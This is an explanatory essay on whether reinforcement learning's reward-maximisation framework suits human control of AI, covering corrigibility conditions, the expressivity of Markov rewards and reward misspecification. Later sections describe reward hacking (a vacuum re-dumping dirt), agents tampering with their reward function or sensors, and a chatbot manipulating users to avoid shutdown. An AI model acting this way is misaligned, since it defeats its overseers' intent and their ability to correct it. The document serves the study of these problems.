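# Does the reinforcement learning problem fit the task of humans controlling general-purpose AI?

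## What is the reinforcement learning problem, and what does human control of AI require?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a decision-maker can learn, largely by trial and error, to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that the decision-maker receives after each action, and the people who set up the problem choose the rule that produces it. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to build programs that play backgammon and Go, bid in advertising markets and help robots grasp unfamiliar objects. It has also shaped a common view of AI in general as something that pursues an objective.

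Human control of AI is less precisely defined than the reinforcement learning problem. It concerns whether people can direct a capable system towards what they want, correct it when it goes wrong, and switch it off. Much of the theory of control uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, but the reinforcement learning problem may not fit this task. It contains an agent, a world and a reward, with no obvious place for a person who watches what happens and then changes their mind.

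### The formal problem

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard reinforcement learning textbook (Sutton and Barto, 2018), divides the problem into an agent, which learns and makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything outside the agent. At each time step t, the agent observes a state Sₜ and picks an action Aₜ. One step later, it receives a reward Rₜ₊₁ and is in a new state Sₜ₊₁.

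Sutton and Barto give the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or, when the battery is low, go back to recharge. It gets a reward of 1 for each can and a reward of −3 if its battery runs out and somebody has to rescue it. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, one policy is to always search when the battery is high and always recharge when it is low.

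The model behind the example is a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the chances of the next state and reward depend on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. Sutton and Barto treat this as a demand on the description of the state, which has to include whatever in the past still matters for the future. (If the agent sees only part of the state, the model becomes a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, and the agent acts on its beliefs about the rest.) Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, write the MDP as a tuple:

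(S, A, R, T, γ, s₀)

Here S is the set of states, A the set of actions, R the reward function, T the transition probabilities, γ the discount factor and s₀ the starting state. Without R, the remaining elements describe a world but no task.

What the agent should maximise is the return, the sum of rewards over time with later ones discounted:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The whole problem is then to find the policy π that makes the expected return from the start as large as possible:

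maximise over π: E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … | s₀, π]

The discount factor γ can change which action is best. Suppose a job gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. Its return is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which sums to 1/(1 − γ), so the job is worth 10 when γ is 0.9 and 2 when γ is 0.5. Now suppose the agent is offered a reward of 5 at once, after which everything stops and it receives nothing more. The agent should refuse the offer when γ is above 0.8 and accept it when γ is below 0.8, although the job, the offer and the world are the same throughout. The discount factor is therefore part of the objective, and whoever sets it has partly decided what the agent ought to do. The formula gives stopping no special status. Sutton and Barto model the end of a task as a state that leads only to itself and gives zero reward forever.

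### Problem, method and trained system

"Reinforcement learning" can refer to this problem, to the methods that solve it and, increasingly, to the systems those methods produce. Holtman (2021), in *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures*, observes that the abbreviation RL can now mean almost any AI that acts autonomously towards a goal. This shift in meaning causes trouble in arguments about control.

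The reinforcement learning problem defines what counts as a good policy, but not how to find one. An algorithm is a procedure for finding or approximating such a policy, for instance by averaging the returns that followed each state in past experience. A trained system is the result of running an algorithm for a finite time on finite experience, and is typically a neural network that maps observations to actions. The network may score poorly on the reward in situations that did not occur in training, and it need not represent the reward at all. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, notes that philosophers still disagree about whether goal maximisation is a good description of artificial agents.

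Whether the formulation defines people's task well is a separate question from whether trained systems behave like its ideal agent. An MDP with a reward for winning describes a mediocre chess program's task very well, even though the program is poor at maximising that reward. A household assistant could be superb at maximising a badly chosen reward.

### The standard model

Reinforcement learning is one instance of what Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls the standard model of AI, in which people define the objective and the machine does the rest. He traces this model from Aristotle's remark that we deliberate about means, not ends, through the theory of expected value to von Neumann and Morgenstern. They showed in the twentieth century that an agent with suitably consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising expected utility. Other disciplines also take the quantity to optimise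 from outside the theory: control theorists minimise a cost function, operations researchers maximise rewards, statisticians minimise expected loss, and economists maximise the utility of individuals or the welfare of groups.

The pattern comes with a definition of intelligence. Holtman reports that AI researchers usually equate intelligence with maximising a reward metric efficiently, and general-purpose intelligence with the ability to maximise any reward metric someone might supply. This is attractive for research because benchmarks can measure progress, but it makes the reward function the only specification of what the system is for. Holtman compares the result to the division of labour in software firms, where a specification team works out what the affected people need and an implementation team builds it. In his account, mainstream machine learning researchers do the implementation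 team's job and leave others to find out what people want and to settle conflicts when they want different things.

Abel and colleagues draw a similar distinction within the theory. In their thought experiment, Alice has a task in mind for Bob, a learning agent, and writes a reward function to convey it. They separate the task itself from how Alice expresses it, and propose to treat reward only as the expression. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, go further and use two symbols where the ordinary MDP has one, R. They write r* for the designer's actual preferences over outcomes and r̂ for the proxy that the agent optimises, because they hold that human preferences are too complex to codify. For a coding agent that maintains a company's software, r̂ might count the unit tests passed, come from a model fitted to people's ratings, or combine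 several such sources.

Russell objects that the definition of human intelligence was applied to machines unchanged. It makes sense to call people intelligent for achieving their own objectives, because they are entitled to pursue them, but machines have no such entitlement and we should want them to pursue ours. In a companion essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he keeps the standard model as the special case in which people specify their objectives completely and correctly. He thinks that case is unlikely outside the laboratory or an artificial setting such as a simulated chessboard.

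Reinforcement learning researchers also have doubts, for different reasons. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) says that the field has focused on modelling environments more than agents, and has treated learning as solving a task when it might be better treated as adaptation. The paper proposes dropping both habits, but asks only for more nuance about the idea that reward maximisation can capture every goal.

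The mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, raised the worry about objectives before the formalism became dominant. He did so in a lecture that became Wiener (1960), *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. By then, checkers programs could beat the people who wrote them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Wiener worried about machines' speed as much as their skill. A person controls a machine by seeing what it does and reacting, so a machine that outpaces its operator may finish before the operator knows anything is wrong. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. If people cannot step in effectively once the machine is running, he warned, they need to make certain beforehand that "the purpose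 put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

Wiener's sentence is a conditional, though readers tend to remember only its second half. He demanded a correct purpose from people who can no longer intervene. People who can still intervene can tolerate a purpose that is somewhat wrong. The standard model relies entirely on the purpose being right, but most of what people mean by control is the ability to intervene.

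### What control asks for

Russell defines general-purpose AI as systems that can quickly learn to perform at a high level in any task environment where humans can. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) write that people want such a system to be able to solve any solvable task, and want to be able to steer it towards any particular one by some form of input. In their account, reinforcement learning looks like a way to get both. People would construct a reward signal that expresses their satisfaction, design an algorithm that learns to maximise expected reward, and ensure that doing the intended task earns more reward than anything else the agent could do. While that last condition holds, a good enough maximiser is general, and people can steer it through the reward. Cohen and colleagues argue that the condition fails by default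 for a very capable agent, which could seize control of its own reward.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) criticizes the clause about solving any task, arguing that universal problem-solving is either impossible or empty. A rich enough class of tasks includes problems that no algorithm can decide, such as whether an arbitrary program will ever halt. If one narrows the class until success is possible, "universal" just means "competent within these bounds". Cohen's version avoids the first objection by including only "solvable" tasks. The second objection seems fair, but it matters little here. Russell's definition already measures generality against what humans can do, and the need to steer a system is just as pressing if it can do a very wide range of tasks rather than all of them.

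People steer a system in this sense at the start, but control also includes what they do afterwards. The usual reference point is the definition of a corrigible system that Soares and co-authors introduced in 2015 and that *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) quotes in full. Such a system tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers, it tends to repair broken safety measures (or at least report the breakage), and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. Thorstad uses a narrower version: the system shuts down on request in the relevant circumstances, does not try to prevent the request, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The last condition is needed because a machine that never does anything would meet the others. Thorstad doubts the standard arguments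 that such a system is hard to build, but both sides of that dispute accept the requirement itself.

Carey and Everitt show how much a precise version has to contain. Their example is a highly competent chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. It might steer the conversation so that the person never asks it to stop, or it might receive the request and open a new chat window. They write H = 0 for a request to shut down and S = 0 for the event that the system, with any subsystems it has created, really has shut down. They then ask for three properties:

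- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If the request comes, whatever brought it about, shutdown follows.
- Vigilance: the person does ask for shutdown whenever, on the information they have, letting the system continue has lower expected value for them than stopping it. The system has to act so that this stays true, which rules out deceiving the person about its plans.
- Caution: the expected value of shutdown to the person is never below a neutral level of zero. Without this, a system could make itself so indispensable that nobody would dare to switch it off.

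Together, these conditions guarantee that the person does no worse than neutral in expectation. If continuing would be worse than stopping, the vigilant person asks the system to stop, and the obedient system does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping, and caution ensures that stopping is no worse than neutral in expectation. The guarantee is modest. Carey and Everitt concede that a system could meet all the conditions while curing cancer and manipulating people into giving it more computing power. The guarantee also depends on the particular person as well as the system, so the same policy might pass with an attentive overseer and fail with a distracted one. In an MDP, by contrast, a policy is scored only against the reward function R.

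Versions of these demands now appear in law and company policy. Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, people overseeing a high-risk system should be able to override or reverse its output and halt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure. The first item in the summary of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models is that they should not undermine appropriate human mechanisms for overseeing AI.

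A stop button lets people halt a system but not change its objective. Wiener's factory owner may have wanted as many bottles as possible in January and none by July, even though the original instruction was correct. Control therefore also requires that people can replace the objective while the system is running, and that the system does not try to preserve the old one.

In the textbook formulation, a human's correction would be part of the reward. Sutton and Barto suggest in passing that the can-collecting robot might get negative reward when it bumps into things or when somebody yells at it. This treats a person's objection as a penalty, just like a collision. The robot can reduce that penalty by behaving better or by staying out of earshot, and the formula doesn't distinguish between the two.

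Measured against these requirements, the reinforcement learning problem rests on five assumptions.

1. The objective is given. Somebody outside the problem supplies the reward function, complete and correct, before the agent acts. The agent need not know the function, and often learns about it only by receiving rewards, but there is no further fact about what people want that could overrule the signal.
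2. The objective can take the form of a scalar sum, one number per step, added up over time. The claim that every goal fits this form is the reward hypothesis.
3. The reward channel is intact. Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent's power to change arbitrarily, because it defines the task. On paper that is a stipulation. In a building with a computer and an operator in it, it is a claim about what the agent can reach.
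4. The human is outside the problem or part of the environment. As designer, a person writes R and leaves. As bystander, the same person is one more thing that the transition probabilities describe, like the battery. Assistance games, a later proposal, make the human a player instead.
5. The objective stays fixed. Neither R nor γ changes while the agent acts, so a person who comes to want something different has, formally, posed a new problem, and the agent is still solving the old one.

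## Can a reward function express what people want?

In 2004 Richard Sutton, co-author of the textbook, proposed the reward hypothesis, the claim that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. Bowling, Martin and colleagues point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023) that if this is true, and if intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, as John McCarthy described it, then solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI. If the hypothesis is false, no reward function can express some of what people want from an AI they are trying to control, however carefully they write it.

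*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its abilities arise because they help an agent maximise reward. A squirrel that minimises hunger needs perception to find good nuts, memory to recover them and social skills to stop other squirrels from stealing them. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would need language to predict mess from conversation, and social skills to get young children to make less of it. Silver and colleagues warn in a footnote that this proposal is different from Sutton's reward hypothesis, which is about whether every goal can be expressed as a reward. They also suggest that the path to general intelligence may be quite robust to the choice of reward, since many different rewards in a rich world would call for similar abilities. If so, a system's competence is poor evidence that its reward was the one people wanted.

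### What it means to express a task

A reward function can easily express a single best policy by giving the agent 1 whenever it does what that policy would do and 0 otherwise, which makes the policy optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, therefore regard the question as rather trivial if a task is just one fixed, deterministic policy. But they argue that designers can rarely find the best policy in a complicated environment, so the reward also has to rank the mediocre policies that training actually produces.

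In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel and colleagues let the task that Alice has in mind for Bob take three forms:

- a set of acceptable policies, all of them optimal, with every other policy worse;
- a partial ordering of policies, with perhaps a few great ones, some to avoid and no opinion about the rest;
- a partial ordering of trajectories, which are particular courses of events. This covers instructions such as "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or else the subgoal within twenty".

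A Markov reward function, which depends only on the latest step, expresses the task if the returns from the start state (expected returns, for policies) are in the order Alice wants. Abel and colleagues prove that each form of task includes cases that no Markov reward function expresses. Some of these cases remain even if Alice can also choose the discount factor or the transition probabilities.

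Their most instructive counterexample needs only two states and two actions. We can illustrate it with a robot caretaker that walks back and forth between the front and back gates of a yard. At each gate, it either locks the gate or leaves it open. The owner wants exactly one gate open and does not mind which. The state consists only of which gate the robot is at.

Write V(lock, open) for the return of the policy that locks the front gate and opens the back one, and so on. The robot's route is the same whatever it does, so each return is the sum of a term f for the choice at the front and a term b for the choice at the back. Then:

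V(lock, open) + V(open, lock) = f(lock) + b(open) + f(open) + b(lock)

V(lock, lock) + V(open, open) = f(lock) + b(lock) + f(open) + b(open)

The right-hand sides are equal. But if both "different actions" policies were better than both "same action" policies, the first sum would be larger than the second. So no Markov reward expresses what the owner wants. Any reward that makes the two acceptable policies optimal also makes the other two optimal.

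The failure depends on the exact request. Suppose the owner only wants at most one gate open. A reward for every gate the robot locks would then rank "both open" below all three acceptable policies. But it would also rank "both locked" above the other two, so the owner has to accept a preference they did not ask for.

Abel and colleagues give another kind of counterexample, in which two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. Their returns are equal under every reward, so no reward can favour one of them. Bowling and colleagues set such cases aside because the two policies produce identical outcomes, but these cases seem to matter for human control. A system that would obey a stop order and a system that would resist it have the same return if nobody ever gives the order, and Carey and Everitt's obedience condition concerns what would happen if somebody did. A reward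 can give the two systems different returns only if there is some chance that the order will be given.

### Testing whether a reward exists

Alice need not guess whether her task is expressible. Abel and colleagues give polynomial-time algorithms which, for any finite environment and any task of these three forms, find a suitable reward or report that there is none. They work because a policy's return is linear in the rewards:

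V(π) = Σ ρ_π(s, a) R(s, a)

Here ρ_π(s, a) is the expected number of times that policy π takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. Each requirement that one policy beat another is therefore a linear inequality in the unknown rewards R(s, a), and linear programming can solve a system of these inequalities. Given a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm searches for the rewards that separate them by the widest margin from the policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one action. If the widest margin is zero, the task is inexpressible.

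Abel and colleagues ran this test on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They take this as evidence that the failures also occur outside contrived cases. But the policies that satisfy a human goal usually belong together for some reason, unlike those in a random set, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often a real request would be inexpressible.

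A second experiment used a grid of twelve squares with a goal, a fire and a 35% chance of slipping sideways. The acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the fire. A standard learning method learned one of those policies exactly when trained on a reward from the algorithm, but learned a slightly different policy when trained on the conventional reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire.

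### The axioms behind a reward

Bowling and colleagues approach the question from the other end. They take a goal to be a preference between histories (sequences of observations and actions), or between gambles over histories, and ask what has to be true of the preference for a reward to represent it. Four of their conditions are von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, one is at least as good as the other. Indifference is allowed, but having no view is not.
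- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same flip between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Together, these give a utility u for every history. The agent's reward for taking a step t after a history h can then be the increase in utility, u(h·t) − u(h). But this reward depends on everything that has happened so far, and an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

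A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utility, it says that for any step t and any two futures A and B:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

Putting the same step in front of two futures may shrink the difference between them, by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, but can never reverse it. Their theorem is that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ, each depending only on the step, such that

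u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where the empty history has utility zero. Unrolling this equation gives the familiar return, except that the discount can now differ from step to step. A constant γ below 1 is ordinary discounting, a γ of 1 gives a plain total, and a γ of 0 ends an episode.

The gate owner's preferences violate the fifth axiom because the robot's earlier step reverses which of the same two futures the owner wants. The owner wants the robot to open the back gate if it has just locked the front one, but to lock the back gate if it has just opened the front one.

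So far, the person who holds the preferences has also received the reward. Alice and Bob are different people, a case Bowling and colleagues call "objective goals". The designer has a separate stream of observations, perhaps richer than the agent's, and sends the agent a reward computed from it. The theorem still holds, with the axioms now applying to the designer's preferences about the designer's own histories. This is closer to a person supervising a machine, and it allows rewards that the agent could not work out from its own observations. However, the reward can't express goals about events that never show up in the designer's observations, however much the designer would have minded those events.

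### Where human aims break the axioms

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed in experiments that human behaviour violates these axioms. Bowling and colleagues answer that people's goals are distinct from how they behave when pursuing them. This is a fair reply when people state their goals, but it is weaker when a machine has to infer those goals from behaviour. Some deliberate aims also violate the axioms.

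The obvious problem is that people's preferences may be incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of outcomes they neither prefer one nor consider the two equally good. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Ruth Chang: a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. There may likewise be no overall comparison between happiness and justice. A designer who has no view about their relative value still has to assign one, because a reward function ranks every pair of outcomes.

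Limits on risk can break independence. Suppose the operator of an autonomous taxi wants as much income as possible, provided that expected damage stays at or below 5. Plan A earns 10 with expected damage of 4. Plan B earns 20, but its expected damage of 8 exceeds the limit, so the operator prefers A. If a coin flip each morning decides whether the taxi stays parked, plan A earns 5 on average with expected damage of 2, and plan B earns 10 with expected damage of 4, so the operator prefers B. Bowling and colleagues use a similar reversal to show that constrained problems fall outside the hypothesis. One could also take the reversal as a criticism of the limit itself, which lets the taxi offset dangerous days with idle ones.

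Risk aversion is more complicated. Someone might reasonably prefer a guaranteed 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Economists model this by applying a concave function, such as a logarithm, to the total. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action, cannot do the same across all possible trajectories when γ is at least 0.5, because it can transform the return only by rescaling it or adding a constant. Silver and colleagues, however, state that a scalar reward can represent risk-averse utilities. Both seem right on their own definitions. Silver and colleagues allow the environment that sends the reward to depend on the whole history, so it could give a single reward at the end, equal to the logarithm of the total.

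No reward can express some other attitudes to risk. Suppose a goal subtracts 3 points for each unit of variance in the total. A coin flip between 0 and 1 then scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, which is worse than a certain 0, even though the flip cannot end below 0. This violates the independence axiom, and remembering more of the past does not fix it. It is also hard to see why anyone should want such a goal. The Allais paradox, which Abel and colleagues cite in *Three Dogmas*, is a better case against the axiom. Many people give up expected winnings for certainty in a way that independence forbids, and some defend the choice on reflection.

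Skalse and Abate show that a single Markov reward can replace several if and only if the designer wants a fixed weighted sum of them. Except in degenerate cases, it cannot express "maximise whichever objective is doing worst" or "safety first, and speed only to break ties". The second example matters for control, but for any finite list of policies, a weighted sum with a large enough weight on safety gives the same ranking. The impossibility arises because policies that choose actions at random can differ in safety by arbitrarily small amounts, and few designers would sacrifice all speed for a safety difference of one in a trillion.

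Skalse and Abate's last class of tasks, which they call modal, is closer to what people mean by control. A reward depends on what happens, whereas a modal instruction such as "always be able to return to the start" depends on what could happen. An ordinary reward can express this task in any one known environment, but somebody has to work out every state from which return is impossible and penalise each one. No single reward works in all environments unless the modal part of the task makes no real difference. "Preserve people's ability to correct you", part of the usual definition of a corrigible system, is a modal instruction.

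*The Reward Hypothesis is False*, the title of an earlier statement of Skalse and Abate's argument, is too strong. Their proofs concern rewards computed from a fixed description of the state, whereas Sutton's wording of the hypothesis requires only that the agent receive a number.

### Repairing the failures

Enlarging the state solves the gate problem. The state can include what the robot did at the previous gate, and the reward can be 1 whenever the robot now does the opposite. With γ at 0.9, both acceptable policies then have a return of 9 and both unacceptable ones have a return of 0. This is a legitimate fix, since the textbook's definition of a state already requires it. Letting the reward depend on the history has the same effect but keeps the memory elsewhere, for instance in a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks progress through a task.

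The task with two gates needs only one extra bit of memory. Judging whether an agent kept a promise made last spring, or treated customers fairly over a year, requires a much longer record. Abel and colleagues doubt that general history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length.

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) keeps the state small and uses several rewards, each with a minimum total that an acceptable policy must reach. In the gate example, one reward gives 1 for each gate the robot opens and must total at least 2. The other gives −1 for each opening and must total at least −8. With γ at 0.9, the discounted number of openings is 0 if the robot always locks, 10 if it always opens, and about 4.7 or 5.3 under the two acceptable policies, so only those two of the four meet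 both minimums. Miura proves that such rewards and minimums exist for every set of deterministic policies, provided that no acceptable policy makes exactly the same expected visits as an unacceptable one.

The restriction to deterministic policies matters because a robot that flips a coin at every gate also opens 5 by the same count, so it passes even though it often leaves both gates open. Its expected visits to each state and action are exactly the average of those of the two acceptable policies, so extra dimensions can't exclude it without also excluding one of them, and only memory helps.

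*Scalar reward is not enough*, a published response to Silver and colleagues, also argues for vector rewards. There are many other languages for objectives, including temporal logic, whose formulas can state that something must always or eventually hold. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 of them and found none that was both dominantly expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. For example, reward machines, temporal logic and long-run average reward can each express a task that the other two cannot. Subramani, Williams and colleagues add that many methods for learning a reward from people assume a Markov reward, so the limits of Markov rewards also apply to systems whose designers never write a reward by hand.

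### The three dogmas and their successors

In *Three Dogmas*, Abel and colleagues ask designers to know which axioms they accept when they write down a reward, and to stay open to other languages for expressing goals. The field has neglected agents, and its theory has a standard model of an environment, the Markov decision process (MDP), but none of an agent. The paper also criticizes researchers for treating learning as a search for a solution. This matters for control because a system that has finished learning cannot take in a correction.

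Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, depart further from the standard formulation but keep its objective, since they still assume a goal that satisfies all five axioms. They drop the MDP because a real agent can never return to an earlier state of the world, and they drop the optimal policy because finding one would end learning. They evaluate an agent by how much better it would have done, in the situations it actually met, if it had systematically modified its policy, rather than by its expected return. They concede that this does not rank two agents, since each meets different situations.

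In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) use biology to attack the axioms themselves. They argue that completeness fails because evolution produces organisms, such as grass and grasshoppers, that no single scale can rank. This is unconvincing as a point about goals, because the lack of such a scale does not show that any agent has incomplete preferences. Their argument about independence is better. An animal's temperature or acidity has lethal limits, so its drives work as thresholds to satisfy rather than quantities to maximise. Thresholds produce the same reversals as the taxi's damage limit. Hamidi and Deacon accept that having many drives would not by itself rule out a scalar reward.

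*A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) objects instead that reward maximisation makes plans hard to build from reusable parts and hard to verify, a problem that could remain even if a goal satisfied every axiom.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare a reward to a sentence and the preference behind it to the sentence's meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, and different reward functions can express the same preference, much as "eat out less" and "cook at home more" describe nearly the same goal. On this view, Markov rewards are popular largely because they suit the standard planning algorithms. That is a good reason to use them, but not evidence that people's goals have the same form.

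### Existence and authorship

These theorems show that a suitable reward exists if a person's preferences are coherent and the state records enough of the past. Marklund and colleagues don't contradict themselves by positing a true reward r* that is too complex to codify, because a function can exist even if nobody can write it down.

Even the methods for constructing a reward function require Alice to have a full account of what she wants already. The algorithm of Abel and colleagues finds a reward for a set of acceptable policies, but it needs the complete transition probabilities and a list of those policies. With four states and three actions there are 81 deterministic policies, and a patient person could judge them all. With twenty states and three actions there are about 3.5 billion, too many to judge one by one.

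She also has to know which environment Bob will be in. Abel and colleagues prove that even when a task can be expressed by some reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that expresses it in all of them. This hardly matters for a chess program. But a general-purpose system is useful largely because it can work in places its designers did not foresee. If someone must choose one reward for it in advance, a guarantee that each environment has some suitable reward is little help.

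Silver and colleagues suggest that when a goal is of the "I'll know it when I see it" kind, a person could supply the reward as events unfold, through ratings or spoken reactions. Alice would then not have to describe in advance everything she might object to. But the agent would maximise the reward she gives, which depends on what she notices and on what the agent lets her see.

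## What happens when the reward is not what people meant?

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* describes a robot vacuum whose designers reward it for the dirt it picks up. The robot can get more reward by dumping dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again than by leaving the floor clean.

Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for each unit of dirt, the floor has three units, and in one step the robot can pick up one unit or dump one. With γ at 0.9, cleaning the floor and stopping gives a return of

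1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71

If the robot then dumps one unit, picks it up, and carries on like this forever, its return is

2.71 + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁶ + 0.9⁸ + … ≈ 6.16

If the robot could dump all three units in one step, the return would be about 7.88. This is reward misspecification, which means that the reward function the designers wrote differs from what they wanted. The robot correctly solved the problem they posed, but a less capable robot that never discovered dumping would have left the floor clean.

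A penalty for dumping can stop this cycle, but it leaves the robot other ways to make dirt. Dumping a unit and picking it up again is worth 0.9 minus the penalty, so any penalty above 0.9 is enough to stop it. But if the room also has a plant pot with five units of soil in it, the robot can raise its return from 2.71 to 5.40 by tipping over the pot, which doesn't count as dumping. A better repair subtracts 1 from the reward for every unit of dirt that lands on the floor, whatever the cause, though this gives the robot a slight incentive to keep the door shut. Whenever somebody walks in with muddy shoes, the robot loses 1 for the dirt and regains only 0.9 by cleaning it up one step later, a net loss of 0.1.

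### What the reward leaves out

The last version of the reward does not cover whether people can use the room. An optimiser may sacrifice things the reward leaves out, because it gains by doing so when they compete for resources with things the reward includes.

For example, suppose the robot divides ten units of effort between cleaning (x) and taking care not to break things (y). The reward is x, but the value to the owner is ln x + ln y.

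| Cleaning (x) | Care (y) | Reward | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 9.99 | −2.30 |

The owner does better at first, then worse, and the value falls without limit as care approaches zero. Someone who watched only the early stages would conclude that the reward was good.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse the general case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, people want more of every attribute of the world, but the reward depends on only some attributes, and limited resources force a trade-off between them. Continued optimisation then drives the omitted attributes to their lowest possible levels. How much harm this does depends on how people value the attributes. If the owner's value were simply x + y, leaving out care would do no harm. If it were √x + √y, the value would fall from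 4.47 at the even split to 3.16, a real but bounded loss. Omissions are therefore most worrying when people cannot make up for the loss with more of something else.

### Means mistaken for ends

A reward can also go wrong by including too much. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) imagine an AI assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables, it should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. If she only wants to be healthy, an assistant that rewards itself for serving vegetables has mistaken a means for an end.

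This can lead to the worst possible result, even though it rewards the agent for making progress in the way a person would. Marklund and colleagues construct an example with three states, which we can think of as ordinary life, packing and a holiday. Ordinary life gives a reward of 0, and each day there the agent has a small chance of getting to pack. Packing gives −1, and the agent can keep packing or leave for the holiday. The holiday gives a large reward and leads straight back to ordinary life. The agent maximises its average reward per day.

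Suppose the holiday is worth 20 and the daily chance of getting to pack is 1%. The best policy repeats a cycle of about 100 days of ordinary life, one day of packing and one day of holiday. It earns 19 points every 102 days, or 0.19 a day. Now suppose the written reward gives packing +1 instead of −1. Under this reward, taking holidays earns 21 points every 102 days, or 0.21 a day, but packing forever earns 1 a day. The agent therefore packs forever, and its true average reward is −1 a day, the lowest any policy can get.

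The general result describes the faulty reward r̂ as a mixture:

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV*

Here r is the true reward, V* is how good the future looks from each state under the best policy, and β is the degree of confusion between the two. However small β is, every policy that maximises r̂ stays at the intermediate state forever if the final reward is large enough and takes long enough to reach.

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties of environments that make this happen:

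- Some states give a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
- Other states lead to high rewards and the agent can visit them often, but their own rewards are well below average.

The theorem covers only the three-state example. The paper predicts the same failure in more complicated environments with these properties but does not prove it.

Value could be confused with reward even if nobody writes a bad reward by hand. A person who compares two short clips of behaviour will usually consider where each clip is heading, but a common method for learning a reward from these comparisons assumes that the person judges only what happens within the clip. If each clip is a single step and the person judges the future by the optimal value function, V*, then with unlimited data the method learns V*, up to a constant, so more data of the same kind does not correct the error.

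### Tampering with the reward

In all these cases the agent receives the reward exactly as somebody wrote or fitted it. In reward tampering, the agent instead raises its reward by changing how the reward is computed or delivered. The textbook formulation assumes the agent can't do this, but a real agent may be able to influence the program that computes its reward, the sensors that feed the program and the people who update it.

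Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. An agent tampers with the function if it rewrites the program that computes the reward or improperly influences the people who train that program. It tampers with the inputs if it feeds the unchanged program false information. For example, a self-driving car might exploit a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination.

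They illustrate both with a simple grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds. In one version, the reward function mistakenly favours rocks at first, and the user corrects it if the agent walks past. The agent can also reach a square that changes the function directly. An agent that maximises the reward it receives will set the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collect both. In another version, the function correctly rewards diamonds, but the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. It gets the most reward by covering its view with pictures and going to the goal area.

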